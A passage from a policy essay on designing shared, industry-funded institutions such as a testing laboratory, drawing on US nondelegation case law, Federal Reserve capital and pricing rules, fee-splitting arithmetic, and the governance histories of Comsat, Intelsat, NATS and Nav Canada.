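These rulings affect the choice between a profit-making corporation and a non-profit. A profit-making corporation can attract shareholders, which is useful if the facility is expensive, and the Amtrak cases don't prevent it from selling a service. The problem arises when it also writes rules for its rivals. A designer can give the rule-writing to someone else or make the corporation a non-profit. But non-profit status helps little if competitors fill the board. If the five laboratory owners could set testing rules for a sixth firm, they would have a reason to make those rules expensive to follow, even if the laboratory made no profit.

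### Public powers in private hands

A corporation that remains private must satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, which stops Congress from giving a private body the power to regulate. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, gives the example of three car makers. If Congress let one of them regulate the other two, that company could make its rivals sell it parts on favourable terms.

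The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A statute let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal and representatives of more than half the miners jointly set hours that the remaining producers had to accept. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form".

Judges disagree about what was wrong with the coal scheme. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit took the fault to be self-interest, so it could apply the coal case to a public body such as Amtrak. In the Supreme Court a year earlier, Justice Alito had said the fault was private status, because the Constitution gives private bodies no legislative or executive power. On his view, even a private panel of completely impartial scientists could not write binding rules. The safest design meets both objections by keeping rivals from controlling the decisions and giving a public agency the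 final say.

Private firms can still play a large part. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a tobacco inspection law that took effect in a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it. A year later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a new coal law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Romer's plan for a levy that an industry votes to impose on itself resembles the tobacco law, provided that Congress specifies what the vote will bring into force.

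FINRA follows the pattern of the second coal law. Its members elect seven of its governors, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms, but its by-laws require public governors to outnumber those from the industry. It must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and approves them only if they are consistent with the securities statutes. Fee changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

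A FINRA panel hears disciplinary cases first. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then ask the SEC to look at the case afresh, and then go to a federal appeals court. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty. People who want an industry-funded regulator for AI developers often take FINRA as their model, partly because it has worked under this supervision for so long.

FINRA's powers matter more than a voluntary association's because a firm can't leave FINRA and stay in business. A firm expelled from a voluntary association loses the association's services and perhaps some of its reputation. American law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion closes the business.

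That difference decided *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had accused Alpine, a broker in Utah, of violating a cease-and-desist order and began fast-track proceedings to expel the firm. An expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until after the SEC's review. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Dealt Blow by Court in Its Power to Expel Brokerages* (2024) reports that Judge Millett explained that a government actor must supervise FINRA's regulatory work.

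The three judges agreed on expulsion. They treated it differently from other penalties because, as Notice & Comment explains, a later SEC decision could not undo the closure of the firm. Judge Walker would also have stopped FINRA's enforcement case altogether, because he thought that investigating and prosecuting firms was a job for the executive branch, but the other two judges refused to go that far. On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal (No. 24-904).

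*Alpine* was a ruling on a temporary injunction, so the court decided only that the firm would probably win its challenge to expulsion. It did not decide whether FINRA's wider enforcement system is constitutional. A designer who copies FINRA today can be reasonably confident in its rule-making arrangements, but less so in its power to punish.

Horse racing shows the risk of supervising a private rule-maker too weakly. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write national rules on doping and track safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission could reject a rule only if it conflicted with the statute, and in 2022 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that this supervision was too weak. Within weeks, Congress let the Commission change the authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit then upheld the authority's rule-making power but struck down its enforcement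 powers, while the Eighth Circuit upheld the same statute. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told both courts to reconsider them in light of its new decision on a telephone levy.

### Compulsory payments

American telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, runs the fund. Every three months it estimates how much the subsidies will cost and how much revenue the companies will earn. The Federal Communications Commission then sets the percentage of revenue that each company must pay.

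A group called Consumers' Research challenged this arrangement, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit struck it down by nine votes to seven. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The majority held that the private company only advises on the levy. The Commission appoints the company's board, can change its estimates and reviews the company's decisions on appeal. The challengers had complained that the Commission almost always accepted the company's figures, but the majority relied on the Commission's legal authority over those figures.

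The three dissenters objected more to the Commission's power than to the company's. Congress had set no maximum for the levy, and they thought this let an agency decide how much to tax. The majority found enough guidance in the statute's description of the services the fund should support. A statutory cap would still be a sensible precaution, because it would answer the dissenters' main objection with few drawbacks.

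Europe's highest court ruled on a similar levy in 1958. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap and let two private Belgian companies run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The judges said that the community could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under strict supervision, but not broad discretion over policy. European courts have since applied the rule to public agencies too. An American designer can avoid the private nondelegation doctrine by making the corporation governmental, but a European designer would still have to define its powers narrowly.

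The use of the money can create a separate problem under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people pay for speech they disagree with. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory charge on mushroom growers that paid mostly for advertising. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), it upheld a charge of $1 per head of cattle that paid for the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner".

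The Court upheld the beef charge because it treated the advertisements as the government's own speech, which taxpayers can't refuse to fund. Congress had set the overall message, and the Secretary of Agriculture had final approval over every word. Three dissenters argued that few viewers would know the government was responsible, so they could not hold it accountable for the message.

A levy that pays for a laboratory's machines and technicians raises little difficulty of this kind. It becomes a problem when the laboratory also uses the money to publish opinions that some payers reject. The laboratory could pay for those publications with voluntary contributions, or let a public official approve them. Official approval would make the levy legally safer but might make the opinions less candid.

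### Matching powers to supervision

The table lists an institution's possible powers roughly from mildest to most severe. The rows on rules, levies and expulsion closely follow the decided cases. The rows on information, fines and product bans are based on the same reasoning, but the cases did not settle those powers.

| Power | Public supervision it needs |
|---|---|
| Publish advice or test results | None beyond ordinary law, unless a compulsory levy pays for it; then an official should control the message |
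| Set conditions for firms that join voluntarily | None under these cases, though competition law still applies |
| Demand information from every firm | An agency approves the rules on what the body may demand, and firms can appeal to it |
| Collect a levy | A statute sets the purpose and preferably a cap; an agency sets the rate |
| Write binding rules | An agency must approve each rule and should be able to change it; no outside arbitrator can overrule the agency |
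| Fine a firm | An agency can reconsider the facts and the penalty, preferably before the firm pays |
| Expel a firm from a compulsory body | The agency reviews the decision before it takes effect |
| Bar a product from the market | The agency makes the decision itself, or reviews it before it takes effect |

Product bans are the hardest power to assign. A firm with many products can survive losing one for a few months, so a court might accept a short ban with a quick review afterwards. A firm with only one product is in much the same position as Alpine. Waiting for the agency may also leave a dangerous product on sale during the review. The designer can reduce that risk by giving the agency its own emergency power to suspend sales and letting the corporation supply the evidence.

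## Raising capital and setting fees

A facility that competitors share needs money to open and operate, and a reserve in case its income falls. Firms can provide this money as capital, fees or a levy. Each method gives them different reasons to join, leave and press for lenient treatment.

### Capital, fees and levies

Capital is money that owners or members put in and may lose. It pays for buildings and equipment and absorbs losses. A large capital subscription discourages firms from joining unless it brings a dividend, votes or access. Whether they stay depends on what they would get back if they left. Members that can withdraw their money at will may do so at the first sign of trouble, when the facility most needs it, while those that can't have a reason to keep the facility solvent. But owners also expect influence, and if the facility tests their products, they may use their votes to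 make the tests easier.

Firms that pay a fee to use a service risk little by signing up, because they can stop whenever they like. That freedom also gives a large customer power over the facility. If one firm provides a quarter of a laboratory's income, the laboratory's managers know that a harsh report could lead to the loss of that income, even if the firm never threatens to leave.

Firms owe a levy whether or not they use the facility. A firm that dislikes its test results can't stop paying, so it has to take its complaint to the board, the supervising agency or the legislature. Some payers will oppose the levy itself, as American farmers did when they sued over charges to fund advertising. The levy also removes one reason for the facility to do good work, since firms that stop using it still have to pay.

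A compulsory charge can also pay for inspections. Under the Federal Reserve's *Section 9. State Banks as Members*, regulators may bill a state-chartered member bank for the cost of examining it. The bank can't refuse the inspection or choose a more lenient examiner.

### Why banks needed more than private clearing

The Federal Reserve Banks raise capital from their members and charge their users fees. Congress created them in 1913, partly because private arrangements for clearing cheques did not cover the whole country.

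Banks in the larger American cities had formed clearing houses, private associations whose members met to exchange cheques and settle the difference. These worked well within a city, but not for cheques from elsewhere. Some banks deducted a charge when a cheque drawn on them arrived by post, a practice called nonpar banking, so a $100 cheque might bring in only $99.90. To avoid the charge, other banks sent cheques on long detours through banks that would collect them at face value. The Federal Reserve (1980) lists both practices among those the new system was meant to eliminate.

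Clearing houses also protected mainly their own members. In a panic they could issue certificates that members accepted from one another in place of cash, but they had no duty to help outsiders, even though an outsider's failure could harm members too. In 1907 some of the worst runs in New York were on trust companies, most of which did not belong to the city's clearing house.

### Capital that members cannot sell

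The Federal Reserve Act required existing national banks to join the Federal Reserve System within a year or forfeit their federal charters. State-chartered banks could choose whether to join.

Each member bank subscribes to Reserve Bank stock worth 6 per cent of its own paid-up capital and surplus, roughly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has set aside. The first members had to pay half in gold or gold certificates, in three instalments over six months. The Reserve Banks could call for the other half if they needed it. Newer members subscribe on similar terms.

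For example, a bank with $2 billion of capital and surplus subscribes $120 million. It pays $60 million and may have to provide another $60 million on demand. The Act also makes it liable for the Reserve Bank's debts up to a further $120 million, so its total exposure is four times what it has paid.

Member banks cannot sell their Reserve Bank stock or use it as collateral, according to the Federal Reserve's *Section 5. Stock Issues; Increase and Decrease of Capital*. A member must buy more stock as it grows and give some back if it shrinks. These rules keep each member's stake in proportion to its size and prevent outsiders from buying control. A departing member receives the cash it paid in and a little interest, but never more than the stock's book value. If a Reserve Bank closed, anything left after paying its debts, dividends and the face value of the stock would go to the United States.

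The stock therefore resembles a compulsory deposit more than a share in a business. Member banks gain nothing from a Reserve Bank's growth, so they have little reason to push for the kind of expansion that ruined Fannie Mae. But few investors would buy such stock voluntarily.

Members depend on Congress for their dividend. Until 2016 every member received 6 per cent a year on its paid-in stock. In December 2015 Congress cut the dividend for large banks to help pay for a $305 billion transport bill. It did not want to raise petrol and diesel taxes, which had not changed since 1993 (*A Lower Dividend for High Asset Federal Reserve Member Banks*, 2018).

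Banks with more than $10 billion in assets, a threshold that rises with inflation, now receive the lower of 6 per cent and the latest yield on ten-year Treasury notes. Smaller banks still get 6 per cent. With a Treasury yield of 2.5 per cent, the bank in the example would receive $1.5 million a year instead of $3.6 million.

The dividend cut was defensible, because 6 per cent was a generous return on a safe investment when Treasury notes paid far less. But the large banks had bought the stock when it paid 6 per cent, and they could not sell it. A national bank could stop holding it only by switching to a state charter and giving up its membership. A corporation that relies on voluntary investors would have to pay more for capital the next time if it cut their dividend this way. Its charter should fix a formula for the dividend at the start, such as the Treasury yield plus a set margin.

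### Directors whom money cannot buy

The Federal Reserve Act gives each member bank one vote in elections for a Reserve Bank's board, however much stock it holds, whereas owners of an ordinary company have votes in proportion to their shares. Member banks under the same holding company share a single vote.

The board has nine directors in three classes. Member banks elect three Class A directors to represent them and three Class B directors to represent the public. Class B directors may not work for a bank or sit on a bank's board. The Board of Governors, the system's supervising agency in Washington, appoints three Class C directors, who face the same restrictions and also may not own bank stock, and picks one of them as chairman. To stop the largest banks from dominating Class A, the Act sorts members into three groups by size, and a banker can serve only if banks in the same group nominate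 and elect him.

Since 2010 the Class A directors have had no vote on who becomes the Reserve Bank's president. The Class B and Class C directors choose the president, subject to the Board of Governors' approval. Member banks still elect six of the nine directors, including half of those who choose the president, so they keep some influence over the appointment. The Board of Governors' veto, which also covers the pay of directors and staff, is a stronger protection against that influence than the exclusion of the Class A directors.

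### Charging members and outsiders the same price

The Reserve Banks clear cheques, transfer money between banks and process payments such as wages. For decades they charged members no explicit fees for these services. Private companies found it hard to compete with a free service, and banks had little reason to limit their use of it.

The Monetary Control Act of 1980 required the Reserve Banks to publish prices for their services and to offer those services to non-members at the same rates as members. Congress wanted more competition and wanted to replace some of the revenue the Treasury would lose because the Act also reduced the reserves that banks had to keep at the Federal Reserve.

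The Federal Reserve's *Section 11A. Pricing of Services* requires fees to cover all the costs of the services over the long run. Fees must also cover the taxes a private company would have had to pay and the profit it would have had to earn. Otherwise the Reserve Banks, which pay no tax except on real estate, could undercut equally efficient private rivals. Under eCFR's *§ 1271.6 Pricing of services*, the Federal Home Loan Banks must follow the same principles when they sell payment services.

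The Federal Reserve (2025) set this extra charge at $34.1 million for 2026. It budgeted for $556.0 million in revenue from established services, against $502.1 million in expenses and a target profit of $12.6 million. That would recover 108 per cent of costs including the target profit, compared with 103.5 per cent from 2015 to 2024. The Board of Governors normally judges established services over ten years, so a Reserve Bank doesn't have to raise its prices after every bad year.

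Members get stock, a dividend and a vote, but they pay the same prices as non-members, so they have no discount to help them take customers from non-members. If the five firms in the laboratory example owned their laboratory, this rule would stop them from charging a sixth firm twice what they pay themselves.

As customers leave a cheque-clearing service, prices rise for those who remain, which gives them another reason to leave. Americans write fewer cheques each year, but much of the equipment cost stays the same. In 2026 the Federal Reserve doubled its highest monthly fee for banks that receive cheques electronically, from $550 to $1,100, and raised the lowest from $90 to $100. It still expected to recover only 95 per cent of the service's costs. PYMNTS's *Fed Raises Check Fees as Businesses Keep Writing Them* reports that average prices will rise another 5.4 per cent in 2027, after the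 number of commercial cheques sent for collection fell 8.7 per cent in a year.

### Four ways to divide a bill

Pricing is harder for a facility with only a few customers, because each firm's bill depends heavily on how the others pay. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $120 million a year, regardless of how many tests it runs. Its five users have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion. They run 10, 10, 8, 6 and 6 tests a year, so the cost averages $3 million a test. The table shows each firm's annual bill, in millions of dollars, under four rules.

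| Firm | Equal split | By revenue | By use | By revenue, no firm above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($60 billion) | 24 | 60 | 30 | 48 |
| B ($30 billion) | 24 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| C ($20 billion) | 24 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| D ($6 billion) | 24 | 6 | 18 | 7.2 |
| E ($4 billion) | 24 | 4 | 18 | 4.8 |

An equal split favours A and B. It costs E 0.6 per cent of its revenue and A only 0.04 per cent, so it could discourage small firms from entering the industry. A split by revenue charges every firm 0.1 per cent, but a company with a large unrelated business may object to a testing fee based partly on its sales of phones or advertising. The charter could count only revenue from the products that the laboratory tests, although firms would then argue about which products those are.

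Charging for each test gives firms a reason to test less, even though the laboratory exists to encourage testing. If E skips a test, it saves $3 million, but the laboratory's costs don't fall, so the price of the remaining 39 tests has to rise to about $3.08 million each.

The 40 per cent cap lowers A's bill by $12 million and raises everyone else's by a fifth. It is meant to reduce the laboratory's dependence on A. A lower cap would reduce that dependence further but cost the smaller firms more. With five payers, the lowest possible cap is 20 per cent, which would split the bill equally.

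The firms are unlikely to agree by themselves on how to divide the bill. If each had one vote, C, D and E would choose a split by revenue over an equal split. If votes followed revenue, A and B would hold three-quarters of them and choose the equal split. The voting rule would effectively determine the fees, so the charter should fix the method of division before anyone knows who will control the board. The supervising agency could then approve changes.

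A designer can also combine two methods. The Reserve Banks charge many customers a fixed monthly fee that depends on their volume, plus a small amount for each payment. The laboratory could raise $90 million in proportion to revenue and the other $30 million by charging $750,000 per test. A would pay $52.5 million and E $7.5 million. An extra test would cost a quarter of what it would if fees depended only on use, but the fee would still discourage firms from wasting the laboratory's time.

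### Reserves against the loss of the largest payer

If fees are split by revenue, the laboratory loses half its income when A leaves. It could immediately pass the cost to the other firms, but B's bill would then double to $60 million. If B left too, C would face a bill of $80 million, four times what it had agreed to pay. A reserve gives the laboratory time to find new customers or cut its costs before the others leave.

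The reserve should equal the largest payer's annual contribution multiplied by the number of years it must cover, which is the time the laboratory needs to adjust minus any notice period during which that firm still pays. If adjusting takes two years and A can leave without notice, the reserve is $120 million under a split by revenue, $96 million with the 40 per cent cap, $60 million when firms pay by use and $48 million under an equal split. Six months' notice reduces the reserve under the revenue split to $90 million.

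A 10 per cent surcharge on every bill brings in $12 million a year, so saving the $90 million reserve from fees would take seven and a half years. It is safer to collect most of the reserve as capital when the firms join. They could pay half of that capital at once and the other half only when called on, as members of the Reserve Banks do.

Capital that members have pledged but not yet paid is less reliable when there are only five firms, because the firm whose departure causes a crisis may also owe the most. Under the Federal Reserve Act, a bank that voluntarily liquidates no longer owes any part of its subscription that the Reserve Bank has not yet called. A system with many members can absorb the loss, but the laboratory's charter should keep a departing firm liable for its unpaid subscription for a year or two after it leaves.

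A legislature can also take money from a reserve. The Federal Reserve's *Section 7. Division of Earnings* records that Congress took $3.752 billion from the Reserve Banks' surplus in fiscal year 2000 and forbade them to replace it that year. Congress has since capped their combined surplus at $6.825 billion, then lowered the cap by another $40 million in 2021. Anything above the cap goes to the Treasury. The Reserve Banks can operate with a small surplus because they are part of a central bank that can create money. A laboratory can't create money, so its charter should restrict the reserve to named purposes and require the laboratory to refund any excess to the firms that paid it.

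### Threats to withdraw

A large payer can influence the laboratory by threatening to leave, even if it never does. If A's product does badly in a test, A can mention that it is reviewing its membership, and the laboratory's managers may soften their report. The reserve makes this threat less frightening, and the charter can make leaving slower and less rewarding.

State banks that want to leave the Federal Reserve must normally give six months' notice. Without special permission, a Reserve Bank may not cancel more than 25 per cent of its stock in a calendar year for voluntary withdrawals, so a group of banks can't quickly take out most of its capital. But the Board of Governors handles requests in the order it receives them, which gives a nervous member a reason to apply before the others. A laboratory could avoid that race by paying every firm that applies in the same year the same fraction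 of its money.

A firm that has given notice to leave should also have to finish any test under way and accept publication of the results on the usual terms. Otherwise it could leave whenever it expected bad results.

These rules work only if firms agree to them. A firm may refuse to join if it fears being unable to leave, especially if the board can raise its fees after it joins. A cap on annual fee increases would reassure it, as would the right to leave early if the board changes the formula.

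Firms can't threaten to stop paying a levy, because they owe it even if they leave the laboratory. A levy is the stronger remedy when the laboratory's findings can hurt the firms that fund it, since those firms have the most reason to leave. Large payers can still threaten to move abroad or lobby for repeal. The legislature could make that harder by setting the levy for five years at a time, so that a bad report is less likely to coincide with a vote on the laboratory's funding.

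### When to use public money

Congress treated taxpayers as a last resort when it raised capital for the Reserve Banks. If member banks did not subscribe enough, the organisers could offer stock to the public, with a limit of $25,000 per buyer. If that also fell short, the Treasury would buy the rest. Neither the public's stock nor the Treasury's would carry votes. The member banks subscribed enough, so the Treasury never had to buy any. Such a fallback can help a new institution open on time, and it costs taxpayers nothing if the members provide the capital.

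Public money is more useful when a facility must run for years before it has enough customers. The Reserve Banks launched FedNow, an instant payment service, in July 2023. They expected to spend $235.1 million operating it in 2025, but charged banks no participation fee and made the first 2,500 transactions a month free. FedNow handled about 5.1 million transactions from January to August. At that pace, operating costs would be roughly $30 per transaction, and charging the first users the full cost would have driven them away.

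The Board of Governors expects FedNow to need more than ten years to cover its costs. In the meantime, taxpayers indirectly bear much of the expense, because the Reserve Banks pass their surplus earnings to the Treasury. Whether the investment was wise depends on how many banks eventually use FedNow. Private competitors could reasonably complain that they can't afford to give away a service for so long.

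Taxpayers should also contribute when much of the benefit goes to people who will never be customers. If a quarter of the laboratory's value goes to the general public, the government could pay $30 million a year and the firms could divide the remaining $90 million. Under the split by revenue, A's bill would fall from $60 million to $45 million. The laboratory would depend less on A, but it would depend partly on the legislature, which might use the annual budget to influence its findings. A multi-year grant would limit that pressure.

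The case for public money is weaker when firms would have paid anyway, as SEMATECH's members might have done without federal matching funds. A designer should first ask the firms for binding commitments and then use public money to cover any shortfall.

An institution may also ask the government for help after a sudden fall in demand, as happened in the refinancing of the air traffic company NATS. The charter can set the terms in advance. For example, it could require members to lose their capital before taxpayers contribute, and give the government shares or a claim to repayment in return for its money. Members would then have less reason to assume that a rescue would protect their capital.

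## Dividing control and granting access

Firms can agree on how to pay for a shared facility and still disagree about what it should do. Suppose a sixth firm asks the laboratory to test its product. The largest of the five owners may want to refuse, because the newcomer is taking its customers. A small owner may want to accept, because another payer would lower its fees. An outside investor would want the extra income, and the public would want someone to test the product before it goes on sale. The outcome depends on who holds board seats and vetoes, so a designer should work through disputes like this one before assigning them.

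### Why Congress created Comsat

In 1961 the American government wanted a satellite system that could carry telephone calls and television around the world. AT&T was the most likely builder. But officials expected the company to create a monopoly that served only developed countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They wanted the system to reach developing countries too, partly to keep them from becoming communist.

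Government departments disagreed about who should own the system. The Department of Defense preferred a private owner, because it thought public ownership would require legislation and take longer. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself. The Department of Justice also wanted public ownership, because it feared a monopoly. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* describes the congressional hearings of 1961 and 1962 as a struggle for control between public advocates and private businesses. Congress settled on Comsat, a profit-making company in which AT&T could own shares but could not easily take control.

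The 1962 Act limited telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers, to a combined half of Comsat's voting stock (the text appears in *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA). Each carrier needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to own any. Nobody else could own more than 10 per cent. To attract small investors, the first shares could cost no more than $100 each. The sale raised $200 million, and investors wanted more shares than Comsat was offering.

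The FCC could also order one carrier to sell shares to another at a fair price, which stopped AT&T from keeping the carriers' half of the shares to itself. Carriers could not count their voting shares among the assets on which regulators let them earn a return, so they could not bill telephone customers for the investment.

Comsat had fifteen directors. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six carrier seats no matter how much stock it held.

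The other shareholders elected six directors, whom Forethought describes as representing the general public. But these shareholders wanted a profit, while telephone callers wanted cheap calls. The President's appointees were the only directors whom shareholders did not elect.

### The arithmetic of a fifteen-seat board

When all fifteen directors voted, a motion needed eight votes to pass. The carriers had six directors, the other shareholders had six, and the President had appointed three, so no group could pass a motion alone but any two could. If each group voted together, the three appointees were as useful to an ally as six directors would have been.

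That result depends on how many votes a motion needs to pass. The table shows what would have happened if the charter had required more than eight.

| Votes needed | Groups that can pass a motion | Effect of the President's three votes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | Any two | They decide the result when the other groups disagree |
| 10, 11 or 12 | Only the carriers and the other shareholders together | None |
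| 13, 14 or 15 | Only all three together | They can block anything |

A designer might raise the threshold to ten to protect minorities, and accidentally make the government's directors powerless.

The number of seats a group holds matters more when its members don't vote together. The carriers needed only two votes from outside their group for a majority, whereas the President's appointees needed five. Extra seats also protect a group's influence when some of its directors are absent. A board of seven, seven and one would have the same winning pairs as Comsat's, but the other groups could tie if the single government director was absent. At Comsat, two of the President's appointees could be absent and the third could still settle a dispute between the other groups.

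The board gave the public less protection when the carriers and the other shareholders agreed. If both groups wanted to avoid unprofitable routes to poor countries, for example, they could outvote the President's appointees by twelve to three. Giving the government more seats would not have solved that problem unless it had a majority, which would have made Comsat more like the agency that Congress had decided against.

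### Comsat's part in Intelsat

Comsat could not build a worldwide system alone, because it needed other countries to build or host ground stations. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia created Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the satellites. Comsat managed the system and cast the American votes.

Each country's share of the vote depended on how much it used the system, which Intelsat first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without its support. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European votes to pass these decisions.

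On some of these matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but could not block it if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. The other members had accepted American dominance only as a temporary arrangement. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40 per cent and moving management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979.

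Congress also amended the rules for Comsat's board in March 1969, according to the U.S. Code. In an amended text from JAXA, the carriers' six seats depend on how much stock they own. Competition then weakened the case for having special rules at all. The original Act had not ruled out additional satellite systems if the national interest required them (U.S. Code, 2004). Intelsat began to compete with domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

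A 1999 Senate committee report argued that the ownership rules put Comsat at a disadvantage, partly by limiting its access to capital. The rules on its board and stock lapsed on 17 March 2000, and the defence company Lockheed Martin bought Comsat later that year. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Congress had written Comsat's rules to stop the carriers from dominating a monopoly, but the rules stayed in force for many years after the monopoly ended. A charter could avoid this by requiring the legislature to review ownership limits once customers have another supplier.

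### NATS and its airline owners

The British government let one group of customers take charge of NATS, the air traffic control company that has a monopoly over British airspace. Until 2001, NATS belonged to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which also regulated its safety. NATS needed about £100 million of new investment a year but had to compete with the rest of the public sector for the money.

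In July 2001 the government sold operational control and 46 per cent of the shares in National Air Traffic Services to the Airline Group, a consortium of seven airlines that included British Airways, Virgin Atlantic and easyJet. The government kept 49 per cent, and an employee trust received 5 per cent, according to the National Audit Office's *The Public Private Partnership for National Air Traffic Services Ltd* (2002).

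Airlines had a good reason to want NATS to work well. Its charges averaged about €480 a flight in 2000, and air traffic delays cost airlines another €170 to €250. The Airline Group said it would reinvest any profits, at least in the short to medium term, because its members would benefit more from extra capacity than from dividends.

But these airlines also competed with others that depended on NATS. The National Audit Office thought it would be difficult for NATS to favour its owners. The CAA decided who could use which airspace. Eurocontrol, a European agency, allocated slots to aircraft and charged every airline on the same scale. NATS's licence banned discrimination, and pilots would notice if controllers kept letting a rival land first. NATS could have helped its owners more subtly by investing in the routes they used most, but it had to consult the government, the CAA and its other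 customers about its plans.

The government also kept a golden share, which gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over named decisions. The table lists some of the vetoes over NATS, most of which did not depend on the golden share.

| Decision | Who could block it |
|---|---|
| Reorganising the share capital or obstructing the government's right to appoint directors | The government, through its golden share |
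| Selling shares to an outsider | The government, as an ordinary shareholder |
| Changing the business plan, selling major assets or taking on new debt | The three directors whom the government appointed |
| Raising charges above the legal limit | The CAA |

The board could make decisions only if at least one of the government's three directors attended. These directors could also demand papers and order a special investigation, although by mid-2002 they had never needed to.

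A golden share may not be legal everywhere. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that the British government's golden share in BAA, the airport company, broke European rules on the free movement of capital.

NATS's charges could rise only by inflation minus a set percentage. For the first five years, the government chose a limit between those proposed by NATS and the CAA. NATS also faced penalties for delays, but the government capped them at £5.7 million a year so that managers would not put punctuality ahead of safety.

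### The debt that none of the vetoes stopped

The Airline Group's members put only £65 million into the purchase. Banks lent £733 million, which NATS had to repay, and the government received £758 million. NATS's debt rose from £330 million to £733 million, and it had only £3.5 million left in cash.

The government could have prevented this, but its financial advisers thought that each pound less of debt would probably reduce the sale price by a pound. The limits it negotiated on later borrowing were also generous. NATS needed the government's consent as a shareholder only if debt exceeded the greater of £2 billion or 15 times the company's capital and reserves. NATS and the CAA both warned that the company would be vulnerable, but the government concluded that their fears were misplaced.

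It had based that conclusion on 19 adverse scenarios, and only one included a fall in traffic, a slight dip in the sixth year. The National Audit Office put the traffic figures from three earlier downturns into the Airline Group's financial model. NATS might have coped with a repeat of the 1990 Gulf War, but it could not have paid its debts after a repeat of the 1973 or 1979 oil shock.

Air traffic fell sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Audit Office reported that NATS's revenue from aircraft in flight was about 14 per cent below forecast over the next six months. Most of its costs were fixed, and it could not raise its prices quickly. Its owners could not rescue it because the same downturn had hurt them. Any facility whose owners all come from one industry has this weakness, since they are likely to run short of money when the facility does.

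In March 2002 the government and the banks offered NATS £60 million in emergency loans. The National Audit Office's *Refinancing the Public Private Partnership for National Air Traffic Services* (2004) describes the permanent solution, which took about 18 months to negotiate. The government and BAA each invested £65 million, mostly as loans. NATS planned to cut costs by £170 million over four years. The CAA relaxed the price limit, which would cost airlines about £100 million between 2003 and 2010. It also let NATS raise prices automatically to recover half of any revenue it lost because traffic fell below forecast, or 80 per cent in extreme cases.

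The table shows how little the rescue changed control of the company.

| Shareholder | Shares before the rescue | Shares after | Directors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 49% | 48.87% | 3 |
| Airline Group | 46% | 41.94% | 10 |
| Employee trust | 5% | 5% | None |
| BAA | None | 4.19% | 2 |

NATS now had fifteen directors, as Comsat had when it began. But the Airline Group could win an ordinary vote alone, even though it owned fewer shares than the government and had contributed no new money. Airlines outside the group had to pay the higher charges but had none of the group's power. The government may have had little choice, because the Airline Group wanted to keep its majority and could block any new shares.

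The audit found that the rescue had made NATS's finances more robust. It reported that NATS and the CAA tended to blame the crisis on the debt, while the government put more emphasis on an unprecedented fall in traffic, and concluded that both views had merit. The tests against the oil shocks support NATS and the CAA, because they show that a downturn of a kind that had happened twice in 30 years would have been enough to cause a crisis.

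Canada had chosen a different form of user control. Nav Canada, which runs Canadian air traffic control, has no shareholders and borrows all its capital. In 2001 airlines chose four of its directors, other aircraft owners one, the federal government three and trade unions two. Those ten then elected four independent directors. Airline and government employees could not serve as directors. The five directors chosen by users needed three more votes for a majority.

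Nav Canada expected to lose C$145 million of revenue after the 2001 attacks. It made up C$85 million by cutting costs, C$30 million from its reserves and C$30 million by raising charges 6 per cent. Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts found in *The public private partnership for National Air Traffic Services Ltd* that the British government had dismissed Nav Canada's model too readily. According to the aviation reporter Dunn, the committee also blamed NATS's difficulties on "blind optimism" and the "raiding" of its funds.

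The comparison is a little unfair to NATS because Nav Canada could raise its charges without asking an economic regulator, so its customers bore some of the loss immediately. Nav Canada's reserve fund is easier to copy, and NATS could have had one if the government had accepted a lower price.

### Two rivals under one regulator

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac compete to buy mortgages from American lenders. They turn the mortgages into securities, which pay investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. Each used to have its own system for issuing them. After the government took control of both companies in 2008, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, made them build a single platform. In 2013 they set up a company called Common Securitization Solutions, with each owning half. Since June 2019 both have used the platform to issue a common type of security.

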